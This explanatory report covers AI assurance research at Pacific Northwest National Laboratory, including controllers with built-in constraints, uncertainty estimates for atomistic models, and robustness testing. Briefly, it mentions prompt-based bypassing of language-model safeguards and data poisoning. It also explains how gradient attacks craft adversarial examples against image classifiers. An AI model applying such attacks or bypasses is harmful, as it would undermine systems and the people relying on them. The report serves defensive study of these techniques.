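# Trustworthy AI and AI assurance research at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory

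## The laboratory's AI programmes and what it means by assurance

AI assurance means verifying and validating that an AI system does what people expect of it, safely and securely, in its intended use. Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), one of the US Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories, do this work for tools for running power grids, guarding nuclear material and predicting the results of experiments, where mistakes can have serious consequences. They also develop the underlying methods, which draw on mathematics, control engineering, computer security and psychology.

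### The laboratory and the cost of errors

PNNL dates from 1965 and has its main campus in Richland, Washington. It began by supporting the Cold War mission of the nearby Hanford Site, where the government made plutonium. According to its *Laboratory Agenda* (2025), PNNL now has three missions (scientific discovery, energy resiliency and national security) and four research directorates, with AI and data analytics in the national security directorate. Battelle, a nonprofit research organisation, runs the laboratory under contract, and the Department of Energy's (DOE) Office of Science supports it. For fiscal year 2022, PNNL reported 5,702 staff and $1.34 billion in research spending.

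Government sponsors commission much of the laboratory's work. Under Laboratory Directed Research and Development (LDRD), a national laboratory may also spend a percentage of its operating budget on projects it chooses itself, according to PNNL's *2018 Annual Report Laboratory Directed Research and Development*. LDRD matters to assurance because it can fund general methods that no single sponsor has commissioned.

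The consequences of an error depend on the use. In grid control, timing matters as well as accuracy. The National Academies' *Foundation Models for Scientific Discovery and Innovation* (2025) examines how DOE could use foundation models, the large models that developers train on broad data and adapt to many tasks. It covers control and protection functions with strict deadlines, for which a correct answer that arrives late is a failure.

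Nuclear security is also difficult because the events of interest almost never happen. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence for Insider Threat* (Baweja, Barr and Murphy, 2025) examines AI for catching insiders, people with authorised access who might steal nuclear material or sabotage a facility. Missing an insider is a security lapse, while a false alarm can damage an innocent employee's job and reputation. In laboratory science, a bad prediction mostly wastes time and money at first, but science and security overlap closely at PNNL. For example, PNNL scientists have applied generative AI to the chemistry of radioactive debris from a nuclear explosion, a problem in nuclear forensics, where analysts try to establish the origin of nuclear material.

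### Why a good test score is weak evidence

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers, its parameters, of which a large model has billions. Training starts from examples with known answers. The network computes an answer for each example, a loss function measures how far off the answers are, and an algorithm shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. The cycle repeats many times. Written out, training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss

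(1/n) Σ ℓ(f_θ(x_i), y_i)

small, where x_i is an input, y_i its known answer, f_θ(x_i) the network's answer and ℓ the loss.

Developers often picture this as a landscape. In PNNL's *How Math Reveals the Bleeding Edge of AI* (2025), laboratory mathematician Henry Kvinge describes mountains as weak models and valleys as strong ones. The best place to stop is a broad, shallow valley, which corresponds to a robust model.

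To check the trained network, developers score it on examples held back from training. Accuracy on this test set estimates accuracy only on new examples from the same source. In the field the source changes, for example when engineers replace a sensor or a grid gains solar farms that were absent from the historical record. This difference between the training data and the data a model receives in use is called distribution shift, and a test score alone puts no limit on how far accuracy will fall when it occurs.

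A model can also score well for the wrong reason. Kvinge warns that networks sometimes pick up spurious correlations from the way researchers collected or processed the data, and he compares them to a student who aces a test without learning the material. Suppose that a laboratory had measured every sample of one type on one instrument. A network could then sort the samples by that instrument's quirks, and the test set would reward it for doing so, because the same quirks run through the held-back examples.

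Evaluation is even harder when the events are rare. If one employee in 10,000 is a threat, a program that clears everybody is 99.99% accurate but catches no threats. Measuring only how many real threats a model catches still leaves uncertainty when few cases are known. A model that caught all of 30 known insiders could still miss up to about 9.5% of future ones, at 95% confidence, since 0.905 multiplied by itself 30 times is about 0.05. This also assumes that future insiders resemble past ones. Baweja and colleagues write that evaluators who lack real cases fall back on proxy metrics that may not carry over to real use. PNNL takes a similar view of AI evaluation in general. Current practice can mislead scientists into building models that are biased, opaque or unfit for operation, according to *Trusted and Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, PNNL's page for a suite of testing tools.

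### MARS, about 2019 to 2023

Mathematics for Artificial Reasoning in Science (MARS) was an LDRD initiative on interpretable models that incorporate knowledge of their subject. PNNL's *Mathematics for Artificial Reasoning in Science* describes these "domain-aware" models as able to reason through problems where both the information and the understanding of the model are partial. Domain knowledge can aid assurance by ruling out answers that break physical law, and interpretability gives an expert some chance of spotting a shortcut before it causes harm.

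PNNL names Mark Raugas as initiative lead and chief scientist, with Brian Kritzstein as his deputy. Under them, Mahantesh Halappanavar led AI methods, Emilie Purvine led analytical sciences, and Brett Jefferson, a mathematical psychologist, led human factors. A human factors lead is unusual in a mathematics programme. Jefferson's project measured how power grid operators use machine learning tools.

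On its projects page PNNL gives five focus areas:

- topological and spectral methods, which use the shape of data and the mathematics of matrices to explain and improve deep networks
- decision support that takes account of the people using it
- domain-aware learning for control and for decisions made in sequence
- defence of cyber-physical systems, meaning computers that run physical equipment, against attackers
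- the training dynamics of neural networks, or how a network changes as it trains

The same page has 27 projects. PNNL does not assign them to the focus areas, but their titles divide roughly by subject.

| Subject | Projects | What they address |
|---|---|---|
| Control and modelling of physical systems | 5 | Neural controllers with physical structure built in; an autonomous underwater vehicle; model discovery with uncertainty estimates; critical transitions in multiscale data; choice of mesh and model in simulations |
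| Infrastructure and vehicle security | 5 | Automated red teaming (simulated attack); deception of attackers; text retrieval for cyber defence; threats to groups of autonomous vehicles; efficiency of networked infrastructure |
| Explanation and human judgement | 5 | Explanations in terms of experts' own concepts; the network analysis tool DeepDataProfiler; ARES, on assurance of systems that reason; two projects on grid operators' use of machine learning |
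| Chemistry, biology and manufacturing | 5 | Molecular design; viral pathogenicity; structures from cryo-electron microscopy; mass spectrometry; advanced manufacturing |
| Mathematics and computing | 4 | Deep learning for pure mathematics, and pure mathematics for machine learning; combinatorial and graph methods; quantum neural networks |
| Nuclear nonproliferation | 2 | Analysis of text; early detection of proliferation |
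| Unclear from the title | 1 | Mega AI |

Fewer than half of these directly concern assurance. MARS was primarily a science programme, and some of its projects, such as the search for new molecules, used AI without studying its reliability.

PNNL's pages on MARS give no start or end date. The dated items on PNNL's publication page for the initiative run from December 2019 to September 2022, and PNNL lists a 2023 paper for one project in pure mathematics. Kvinge's profile, from May 2025, calls MARS a four-year investment and names its successor. Counting four years from the earliest dated talk would give an end date of December 2023. *Machine Learning meets Algebraic Combinatorics* (2025), a collection of research-level mathematics datasets, also lists MARS as its funder, though its later date may only reflect the usual delay between research and publication.

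The successor to MARS is an investment in generative AI under Nathan Hodas, with Tom Grimes as chief scientist. PNNL's *Generative AI* lists research that combines mathematics with generative AI among the goals, so this part of the MARS agenda continued under a new name.

### The Center for AI and the TRAINS taskforce

PNNL launched the Center for AI, a "virtual" hub, in December 2023 to coordinate AI research across the laboratory. Its director, Courtney Corley, told GeekWire that a shared organisation could better set priorities for computing infrastructure, tools and training. Introducing the Center the following May, PNNL (2024) named safe and trustworthy AI as one of its focuses, especially for the power grid and other critical infrastructure.

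The description has since changed. By November 2026 PNNL listed four core activities for the Center: advancing AI research, building a workforce, supporting projects, and coordinating partnerships and communications. Assurance is not named among them. The Center's page now highlights the Genesis Mission, DOE's initiative to speed up scientific discovery with AI. PNNL (2026) still credited the Center in May with developing governance frameworks alongside models, so the new list does not show that assurance work has stopped. The need for assurance is not shrinking either, as the projects that PNNL (2026) announced in July include continuous AI monitoring of molten salt nuclear reactors.

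Corley also made the laboratory's most sweeping public claim about AI, in a 2024 FedScoop interview, *Pacific Northwest National Laboratory wants to curb AI’s worst side effects*. Asked whether the systems PNNL studies are safe and fair, he said that "nearly all AI systems", and not only foundation models, have "inherent biases and inherent security flaws". He presented this as a laboratory finding, but the interview contains no test results, no count of the systems examined and no reference to a report.

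That September, *An Ethics-Based Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Baweja, Washton and colleagues, 2024) gave Corley's claim some support. It gathered other researchers' evidence that users can use prompts to bypass language models' safeguards, that attackers can poison training data and that models reproduce stereotypes. This evidence makes the claim plausible for language models, but the review does not survey AI systems in general, so "nearly all" remains Corley's professional judgement.

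PNNL also takes part in federal AI testing through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which the US AI Safety Institute, then part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), set up in November 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members, besides the institute, as the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Institutes of Health, and ten DOE laboratories. Members jointly develop evaluation methods and run risk assessments and red-teaming exercises in fields such as nuclear security, biology, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. PNNL (2024) announced in December that it was one of the ten laboratories, with Baweja and Hodas as its representatives.

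In June 2025, the Commerce Department re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which continued to lead the taskforce. NIST reports that TRAINS had participants from more than 10 agencies as of May 2026, but does not name the agencies that had joined.

Much of this testing differs from the usual assurance work. Baweja described the task as finding out, before a model is released, what risks it might pose to the public and whether people could use it for harm. Passing such a test doesn't show that a model would control a power grid well, and a reliable model might fail because it gives accurate advice on a dangerous subject.

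### What counts as assurance

In 2024, PNNL defined assurance as methods of verification and validation, which check whether a system does "what we expect", together with controls that justify trust in the whole chain of software around a model. PNNL researchers had already urged NIST to widen the terms in its white paper on adversarial machine learning, the study of deliberate attacks on models, so that they covered secure AI as a whole (PNNL, 2023).

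In November 2026, PNNL's AI page described research on the safety, security, interpretability and explainability of AI systems in real use. The research covers failures caused by flaws in design and development and by malicious attacks. Researchers apply cybersecurity frameworks to harden models and the software pipelines that feed them, and use topology, algebra and geometry to study how networks behave. "Assured Autonomy" was one of PNNL's six laboratory objectives in 2025.

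The laboratory's AI page treats revealing the reasoning behind a network's decisions as critical to assurance. But the 2024 ethics review, which covers staff use of generative AI, largely sets explainability aside for these models because their reasoning is too hard to recover, even though they are now the most widely used. The review recommends openness about training data, uses and limitations instead, and presents this as a position to revisit as research advances.

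The larger gap in PNNL's definition is the word "expect", because the definition doesn't specify who states the expectation, in what numbers, or for which conditions. The National Academies define assurance more exactly, as an evidence-based process of showing that a system is reproducible, auditable and fit for purpose. The system is judged against acceptance criteria that its developers declare in advance for a specific task and operating regime. Verification checks that developers have implemented the model correctly and that its outputs respect physical principles such as conservation of energy. Validation compares those outputs with the real world, through experiments and trusted simulations.

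For a grid controller, the criteria might fix how often voltage may leave its permitted band during a stated set of disturbances, and how many milliseconds the controller has to respond. Engineers would then test the model in a detailed simulator, on the actual control hardware, and finally in "shadow mode" on the live grid, where they log its outputs without acting on them. The model takes control only if it has met the declared criteria in the simulator and on the hardware. A simpler, certified controller takes over if the model misses a deadline or receives an input unlike its training data. Engineers must requalify the system after any change to the data, the model, the controller or the operating conditions.

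A model that fails can still be used. The National Academies would limit it to the conditions where the evidence is sufficient, or to an advisory role until retraining or a link to a physics-based solver restores its accuracy.

DOE cannot always meet this standard. Requalifying a large model after every change takes computing time and energy. Rigorous verification can be impossible when companies keep their model weights secret. In insider threat detection, there may be too few real cases to test any strict criterion. The National Academies also wrote with foundation models in mind, whereas many MARS projects used single-task networks, for which the same checks require fewer resources.

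Even so, their account suggests questions to ask about any method claimed to make AI more trustworthy. Did the researchers set the pass mark before they ran the test? For what task and range of conditions does the result hold? Does it repeat on different software and hardware? What change to the system would invalidate it?

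## Building in physical constraints and estimates of uncertainty

Those questions are easier to answer if developers plan for them while building the model. Developers can build in limits on what the model may do, which gives testers something definite to check. They can also estimate how wrong each prediction may be, which is called uncertainty quantification (UQ). PNNL researchers have worked on both approaches.

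### Training a controller through a model of the system

Under MARS, Drgoňa, Tuor, Skomski, Vasisht and Vrabie studied neural networks that model and control physical equipment. They started from model predictive control (MPC), a standard engineering method that uses a model of the equipment to find the best sequence of actions over a short period ahead, subject to limits such as a maximum temperature. The controller carries out only the first action, then takes a new measurement and solves the problem again.

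Fast equipment may not leave enough time to solve the problem at every step. In "explicit" MPC, engineers solve it in advance for every situation and store the answers, but the store grows exponentially with how far ahead the controller looks. Drgoňa, Kiš and colleagues (2020), in *Differentiable Predictive Control*, replaced the store with a small neural network. They trained it as follows:

1. Record the equipment's inputs and outputs while it runs.
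2. Train a network to imitate the equipment. Given the current internal state x_k and the control action u_k, this model computes the next state, x_(k+1) = f_x(x_k) + f_u(u_k), and the measurable output, y_k = f_y(x_k).
3. Freeze the model and connect it to a second network, the policy, which chooses the actions. The policy receives the recent outputs, the coming targets and the coming limits.
4. Generate artificial scenarios with varied starting conditions, targets and limits. In each one the policy proposes a sequence of actions and the model predicts what would happen.
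5. Score the prediction with a loss function. Then use the chain rule of calculus to work backwards through the model and find how each policy parameter affected the loss, adjust the parameters and repeat.

Step 5 works because the model is itself a network, so a computer can calculate its slope, which is what "differentiable" refers to. Training the policy requires no expert controller to copy and, after the first recordings, no further experiments on the equipment.

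The loss is an average, over all scenarios and time steps, of

Q_r(r − y)² + Q_du(u_k − u_(k−1))² + Q_y[max(0, y_min − y)² + max(0, y − y_max)²]

plus matching penalties, with weight Q_u, for actions outside their own limits. The first term measures the distance from the target r, and the second discourages jerky control. The penalty in square brackets is zero inside the limits and grows with the square of any violation.

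Such a penalty discourages a controller from crossing a limit but does not prevent it. The researchers gave tracking a weight of 1 and the output limits a weight of 2. Suppose that the target lies a distance d beyond a limit. Counting only these two terms at a single time step, the loss for a violation of size v is (d − v)² + 2v². This is smallest when v = d/3, so a controller that minimized this loss exactly would cross the limit and go a third of the way to the target.

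The researchers tested the method on a vertical tube in which a fan holds a floater at a chosen height. They recorded 9,000 measurements, a quarter of a second apart, and ran the finished controller on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. The target height moved from 20 cm to 15 cm and then to 28 cm, with limits at 13 cm and 30 cm. The new controller's mean squared tracking error was 1.76, compared with 8.97 for explicit MPC, and neither controller crossed a limit. The paper describes this as almost eight times better, but the errors it reports differ by a factor of about five.

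The test setup also favoured the new method, because the explicit MPC controller used a simplified linear model and looked 5 steps ahead, while the neural one looked 32 steps ahead and so could react to a change of target before it happened. Part of this disadvantage comes from explicit MPC itself, which at 10 steps took 66.5 hours to construct and used 65 megabytes of memory, compared with about 0.1 hours and 17 kilobytes for the neural policy.

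In another run, the floater stayed within the limits even when the target moved outside them, which is better than the arithmetic above would suggest. But this evidence comes from one device, and Drgoňa and colleagues state that there is no theoretical guarantee that the system will stay within its constraints or remain stable. The group's *Deep Learning Explicit Differentiable Predictive Control Laws for Buildings* (2021) extends the method to buildings with several inputs and outputs, and also enforces its limits through penalties.

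For simpler systems, Drgoňa, Tuor and Vrabie (2020), in *Learning Constrained Adaptive Differentiable Predictive Control Policies With Guarantees*, added a statistical check. Engineers decide in advance what share of runs must succeed, and with what confidence. They then simulate the controller from m random starting conditions and count the share p of runs that remain stable and within limits. By Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true one, the true share is at least

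p − √(ln(2/δ) / 2m)

with confidence 1 − δ. If all of 10,000 runs succeed, for example, engineers can be 99% confident that at least 98.4% of such runs would.

This is the kind of pass mark the National Academies ask for, but it is valid only if the system is linear, which the floater is not, and the model matches the real equipment exactly. The published algorithm also tests the controller on the starting conditions used to train it. Hoeffding's inequality requires fresh ones, so a careful evaluator would draw a new set.

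### When a neural model stays bounded

A controller trained this way depends on its model of the equipment. Because the model computes each state from the previous one, small errors can compound until the predictions grow without bound. *Dissipative Deep Neural Dynamical Systems* (Drgoňa, Tuor and colleagues, 2020) sets out conditions that prevent this growth. PNNL also lists a 2021 stability analysis of such models among the MARS publications.

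They start from the fact that, at any given point x, a deep network is exactly equal to a matrix multiplication plus a constant:

f(x) = A(x)x + b(x)

The matrix A(x) is the product of the network's weight matrices and of diagonal matrices that record how strongly each activation function passes on its signal. The vector b(x) collects the constant terms. If ‖A‖ denotes the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector, the next state obeys

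‖x_(t+1)‖ ≤ ‖A(x_t)‖ ‖x_t‖ + ‖b(x_t)‖

The main condition is that ‖A(x)‖ is below 1 everywhere in the region of interest, so the state can grow by at most ‖b(x)‖ in one step. Bounding the state over many steps also requires a limit on b. If ‖A(x)‖ never exceeds some a below 1, and ‖b(x)‖ never exceeds β, the state ends up no larger than about β/(1 − a). With a = 0.9 and β = 0.5, the bound is 5. A state of size 20 shrinks to at most 18.5 in the next step, and a state of size 5 cannot grow.

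Designers can guarantee the main condition in advance by keeping the stretching factor of every weight matrix below 1 and choosing activation functions that never amplify a signal, such as ReLU or tanh. They could instead add a penalty to the loss for breaking the condition, which leaves the network freer to fit the data but does not guarantee that the condition holds.

The proof covers a model that has no control inputs and whose full state is observable. It requires the condition to hold at every point of the region and the state to stay inside that region, but the researchers' experiments checked the condition only on a grid of points. The guarantee also applies only to the network, and a bounded model can still predict the equipment's behavior inaccurately.

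Their examples show why a more stable model is not always better. The researchers trained one model on simulated data from a pair of water tanks and another on data from a chemical reactor, without imposing the condition on either, then measured ‖A(x)‖. For the tanks, which are physically stable, it was below 1 throughout. For the reactor, it rose above 1 in part of the region, consistent with the real process, whose heat-producing reaction is unstable without cooling. Forcing the reactor model to meet the condition could have removed a real hazard from its predictions.

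### Recovering equations with error estimates

Another way to make a model checkable is to recover equations that an expert can read. Hirsh, Barajas-Solano and Kutz (2021) do this in a MARS paper, *Sparsifying Priors for Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification in Model Discovery*. They start with a library of candidate terms and use a sparsifying prior to express the assumption that only a few belong in the equations. In one version, each coefficient is either exactly zero or comes from a broad range of values. Combining the prior with the data gives a range for each coefficient and a probability that each term belongs.

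From 50 noisy snapshots of a simulated predator and prey population, the method gave all four true terms a probability of 1.00 and none of the eight false ones more than 0.36. It did less well on a simulated oscillator, giving one true term a probability of 0.50 and one false term 0.70, although its forecasts remained accurate. The data were not enough to determine which equations were right, and the probabilities showed this ambiguity. The researchers resolved it by supplying the rough size of two coefficients, which they knew because they had chosen the equations. The method also cannot find a term that is missing from the library.

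### Two error estimates for a neural network potential

PNNL's later work on UQ concerns much larger models of atoms and molecules. A neural network potential computes the energy of a set of atoms from their types and positions, and the force on each atom from how that energy changes as the atom moves. The network is trained on quantum-mechanical calculations, and according to PNNL's *It’s Time to Get Comfortable with Uncertainty in AI Model Training* (2025), such models can predict in seconds what might take a supercomputer 12 hours. *Uncertainty Quantification for In Silico Chemistry* points out that because these potentials also reproduce the errors in those calculations, UQ measures their error relative to the reference calculation rather than to the atoms' true behavior.

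*Uncertainty Quantification for Neural Network Potential Foundation Models* (Bilbrey, Firoz and colleagues, 2025) adds two error estimates to MACE-MP-0, a foundation model for materials. DOE's Office of Science funded the work, which was part of TEC4 rather than MARS. TEC4 is a project to move large-scale computational chemistry to cloud computing and new hardware.

Most layers in a MACE model turn each atom's surroundings into a list of numbers called a descriptor. The readout layers then convert the descriptors into energies. Both PNNL methods change only the readout layers.

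**Readout ensembling** estimates model uncertainty, meaning doubt about which parameters are right. The researchers make several copies of the foundation model and fine-tune only the readout layers of each. For a new material, the prediction is the average of the copies' outputs, and the uncertainty is their standard deviation. This requires much less computing than training several foundation models from scratch. *Multi-head committees enable direct uncertainty prediction for atomistic foundation models* (2025), published the same year by a group outside PNNL, similarly attaches several readouts to one set of MACE layers. It trains each readout on a different part of the data, with or without overlap, so that they differ.

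**Quantile regression** estimates uncertainty within the training data. Two nearly identical arrangements of atoms may have different reference energies, for example because the original calculations used different settings. The researchers therefore alter the final readout to predict a lower and an upper value instead of a single number. The network learns each value with the quantile loss, also called the pinball loss. For a true value y, a prediction q and a chosen quantile τ, the loss is

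τ(y − q) if y ≥ q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) if y < q

With τ = 0.95 and a true value of 10, a prediction of 9 gives a loss of 0.95, while a prediction of 11 gives a loss of only 0.05. Training therefore pushes the prediction up until about 95% of the true values lie below it, at which point raising it further would no longer reduce the average loss. A second output trained at τ = 0.05 gives the lower end of a nominal 90% interval.

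The researchers applied both methods to MACE-MP-0 and a series of fine-tuned versions, and found that the methods measure different things. For a common material with inconsistent reference energies, the copies may agree closely while the quantile interval is wide, whereas for a rare material the copies may disagree while the interval is narrow. Jenna Bilbrey Pope, who led the work with Sutanay Choudhury, recommends that users look at both estimates.

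Wimer, Mueller and colleagues (2026) note in *Benchmarking the performance of uncertainty quantification methods for neural network-based interatomic potentials* that neural networks rarely keep data and model uncertainty separate in practice, so adding the two may count some of the uncertainty twice.

Pope, Choudhury and Firoz (2025) released the code as *pnnl/SNAP* (Scalable Neural network Atomic Potentials) under a permissive open-source licence. Choudhury says it can "wrap" any neural network potential for chemistry.

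### What "85% confidence" would require

Choudhury also described a larger goal of providing a guarantee with each prediction, so that a chemist could be, say, 85% confident that catalyst A will outperform catalyst B. If the uncertainty estimates are calibrated, about 85% of predictions made with that level of confidence should prove true.

Neither of SNAP's outputs guarantees this. The standard deviation across copies of the model is an amount of energy, not a probability. Quantile outputs at 0.075 and 0.925 would form a nominal 85% interval, but the training loss cannot ensure that the interval contains 85% of new cases, so someone has to check that on held-out data. Bilbrey and colleagues claim less than Choudhury aims for, presenting the two estimates as measures for judging the quality of a model's output. Bilbrey Pope told PNNL that SNAP's metric "mitigates" overconfidence.

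A comparison of two catalysts also needs to account for how their errors are related. Suppose a model puts A ahead of B by 0.10 units of energy, and each prediction has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.07. If the errors are independent, the probability that A really is ahead is about 84%. If they tend to rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9, the probability is above 99.9%. Separate error bars for A and B would be the same in both cases. The ensemble can help because users can compare each copy's predictions for the two catalysts, but the share of copies that favour A is still not a calibrated probability.

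Sharing layers also limits which errors an ensemble can detect, because it detects only those that differ between its members. If the frozen layers give two different atomic environments nearly the same descriptor, every readout receives nearly the same input for both, and the copies' predictions differ little. For example, if the true energy is 10 and all the copies predict between 12.9 and 13.1, the ensemble's uncertainty estimate is around 0.1 when the error is about 3.

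Even ensembles whose models share no layers have this weakness. *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials* (Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of building an ensemble, with 100 models in each, on forms of carbon such as diamond and graphite. Outside the training data, the reported uncertainty often levelled off or even fell as the errors grew. These networks were small, and MACE-MP-0's much broader training may leave fewer materials unlike those it was trained on. But for such materials, the predictions of copies with shared layers can differ less than those of the separately trained models in this study.

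PNNL says the method can identify predictions that fall outside a model's training, but *Heterogeneous Ensemble Enables a Universal Uncertainty Metric for Atomistic Foundation Models* (2025) describes the quantile method as having limited effectiveness on such inputs. That paper promotes a rival metric, so an independent test would carry more weight.

An ensemble whose members share layers can still be well calibrated on familiar inputs. *How to Train a Shallow Ensemble* (2026) describes training members together that share everything but the last layer. The loss compares the spread of their predictions with their errors, and the paper reports well-calibrated uncertainty with negligible extra computation. PNNL's method instead fine-tunes the readouts of a model whose other layers are already trained.

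Users could also calibrate SNAP's estimates afterwards with conformal prediction. They set aside some cases with known answers and divide the size of each error by the model's estimated uncertainty. If they have 1,000 cases and want intervals that contain the true value at least 85% of the time, they sort these ratios from smallest to largest and take the 851st. If that ratio is 2.4, they multiply every future uncertainty estimate by 2.4. The resulting intervals will meet the 85% goal on average, provided the new cases resemble the ones set aside.

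In *Flexible uncertainty calibration for machine-learned interatomic potentials*, Ho, Ortner and Wang (2026) tested calibration on a later version of MACE-MP-0, starting from LLPR uncertainty estimates rather than either PNNL method. LLPR derives uncertainty from how the last layer's inputs vary across the training set (*PET-MAD as a lightweight universal interatomic potential for advanced materials modeling*). Like readout ensembling, it therefore depends on what the earlier layers have learned, so the LLPR results are relevant to readout ensembling but do not measure it directly.

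On lithium chloride, the rank correlation between LLPR's uncertainty and the actual error was only 0.386. Conformal scaling did not change this, because it multiplies every uncertainty by the same number and so preserves their order. Ho and colleagues raised the correlation to 0.589 by training a small network, using the pinball loss, to choose a different multiplier for each atomic environment.

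Their catalyst test is closer to Choudhury's example. They calibrated on surfaces without added platinum and tested on surfaces with it, and the Pearson correlation rose from 0.347 to 0.677. In a simulation, the method picked out the worst prediction in 44–69% of time windows, up from 14–33%, depending on window length. The gains were smaller on two broad collections of materials, where errors depended less on local structure.

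The overall figure can be correct even when the figures for different materials vary widely. Suppose 90% of the test cases are familiar materials, and the intervals contain the true value for 89% of them but for only 49% of the unfamiliar ones. The average is still 85%. Chemists searching for a new catalyst will often work with the unfamiliar materials.

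## Testing models on changed and hostile inputs

Calibrating a model on familiar cases does not show how it will perform on unfamiliar ones, so someone has to test the finished model on inputs unlike its training data. Often the tester did not build the model, and PNNL designed its Trusted and Responsible AI tool suite for testers like this.

### A tool suite for the users of a model

The suite is a set of interactive programs that analysts use to examine a model. PNNL says the suite should help answer questions such as whether the model will work on new data, which examples it gets right, whether it makes the same mistakes as people, and how to choose between several models.

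A single score does not show which cases a model misses. One common score, F1, combines precision (the share of alarms that are real) with recall (the share of real cases that raise an alarm). Two models can have the same F1 even if one misses cases at random and the other misses every case from one type of sensor.

PNNL groups the checks under four dimensions. An accountable model is reliable in the circumstances that matter most, and a transparent one allows an analyst to explore its behaviour and find where it fails. A fair model treats subgroups equitably, and a robust one keeps working when its inputs vary.

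Users apply PNNL's suite when they evaluate a model and again when they deploy it, whereas developers have their own tools for use during training. Users often cannot retrain a model or inspect its parameters, but they may have operational data that the developer never saw, so the suite works with inputs and outputs. It accepts unlabelled data, changing data streams and manipulated data. Without labels, an analyst can see that predictions have changed but not whether they are right.

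The analyst's own investigation shapes the final report, so experts can pursue what looks suspicious, but two analysts could reach different verdicts on the same model. PNNL's description of the suite includes no pass mark set in advance, which the National Academies' definition of assurance would require.

### How much of the input an attacker needs

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Early research mostly assumed that the attacker could alter every part of the input. If a model combines several sensors, an attacker may be able to tamper with only one. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, an LDRD project at PNNL, measured how much this restriction helps the defender. They found that the attacker's success rate depends on a single quantity:

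ε (dim V / dim X)^(1/q)

- X is the space of possible inputs, and dim X is the number of values in one input. A colour image 224 pixels square has 150,528.
- V is the part of that space in which the attacker can make changes, and dim V is its dimension. For an attacker who can alter 50 values, dim V is 50.
- ε is the attacker's budget, the largest total change allowed.
- p sets how to measure that change. With p = ∞, the maximum norm, its size is the largest change to any one value. With p = 2, the Euclidean norm, it is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
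- q follows from 1/p + 1/q = 1, so q is 1 for the maximum norm and 2 for the Euclidean norm.

The researchers attacked three image classifiers: a small network for handwritten digits (MNIST), a larger one for small colour photographs (CIFAR10), and a ResNet50 for the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. For each image they picked a random V, usually a set of pixel values. They then used projected gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the input in the direction that most increases the model's loss and scales the change back whenever it exceeds the budget. They did this with 32 budgets and 32 sizes of V on the two smaller datasets, and with eight of each on 10,000 ImageNet images.

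The attack success curves differed for each size of V when plotted against ε alone, but on all three datasets and under both norms they almost coincided when plotted against the combined quantity. Restricting the attacker made a large difference only when V fell below about 10% of the input. "Success" includes images that the model already got wrong, so the success rate for the ImageNet model, which was 72.84% accurate, starts at about 27% with no attack.

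The same formula follows from a very simple classifier, which adds up weighted inputs and decides by the sign of the total:

f(x) = w_1 x_1 + … + w_n x_n + b

To change the decision, an attacker must push f(x) to zero. Suppose they can alter d of the n inputs, and let w_V be the weights on those inputs. By Hölder's inequality, a change of size ε can move f(x) by at most ε‖w_V‖_q, where ‖w_V‖_q is the q-th root of the sum of |w_i|^q. Some change achieves this maximum, so the attack can succeed whenever

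|f(x)| ≤ ε‖w_V‖_q

If the d inputs are a random selection, their share of the sum of |w_i|^q is d/n on average. Taking the q-th root gives ‖w_V‖_q ≈ (d/n)^(1/q) ‖w‖_q, and the condition becomes

|f(x)| ≤ ε(d/n)^(1/q) ‖w‖_q

The attacker controls only ε and d, which appear together as ε(d/n)^(1/q). Many deep networks behave almost linearly close to a given input, though they are not linear overall. Godfrey and colleagues see the close fit as support for the theory that this behaviour, combined with a large number of inputs, makes adversarial examples possible.

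If an attacker can change only 50 of 500 inputs, d/n is 0.1. Under the maximum norm, this attacker needs 10 times the budget to match one who can change every input. For example, if changing all 500 inputs by 0.01 each is enough, the limited attacker must change each of the 50 by 0.1. Under the Euclidean norm, the limited attacker needs √10, or about 3.2, times the budget. A tester could therefore attack the whole input once and estimate the risk from weaker attackers. The estimate fails if the required change is larger than an input allows, such as a change of 2 to a pixel value that runs from 0 to 1.

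The larger problem is that the formula assumes V is chosen at random. If those 50 inputs carried half of the total weight, the attacker would need only twice the budget under the maximum norm, not 10 times. Godfrey and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can probably do better in a well-chosen V. This matters for the sensor example because the values from one sensor are not a random sample of the input, and the model may rely heavily on that sensor. The formula is also somewhat less accurate when p = 1, where the best attack on a linear model uses the whole budget on the most influential input the attacker can change.

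In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) varied image size and let the attacker change every pixel. They shrank the same pictures to four sizes, from 64 to 400 pixels a side, and trained 192 networks, each on a single size. For the most robust network at each size, they measured the mean squared change per pixel value needed for attacks to succeed 90% of the time. From the smallest images to the largest, the required change fell about sixfold for photographs of food and more than twentyfold for identifying which AI system generated a picture.

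Both studies fit the idea that many tiny changes add up. Larger images are easier to attack only in the sense that each pixel needs to change less. The largest images have 39 times as many pixels as the smallest, so by the same figures the total Euclidean change needed rose by a factor of 1.3 to 2.7.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is geometry, the data or the design of the networks. They also found that, on the largest food photographs, defending a ResNet50 by training it on attacked images as well as clean ones made the mean squared change needed to fool it about 33 times as large.

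### Editing a model can make it less robust

Owners also alter the model itself. Model editing changes a few of a trained network's parameters to correct a specific fault, which costs much less than retraining. An image classifier might recognise cars on roads but not on snow, for example, and an edit could fix this from a small set of examples. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Edit at your own risk*, a MARS-funded study, tested what such edits do to accuracy under distribution shift. They defined two out-of-distribution (OOD) penalties:

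original task OOD penalty = Acc(edited model, shifted original data) − Acc(original model, shifted original data)

editing task OOD penalty = Acc(edited model, shifted editing data) − Acc(edited model, unshifted editing data)

If a classifier scores 60% on blurred pictures of all kinds before the edit and 57% afterwards, its original task penalty is −3 percentage points. If the edited model scores 80% on clear pictures of cars on snow but 65% on blurred ones, its editing task penalty is −15 points.

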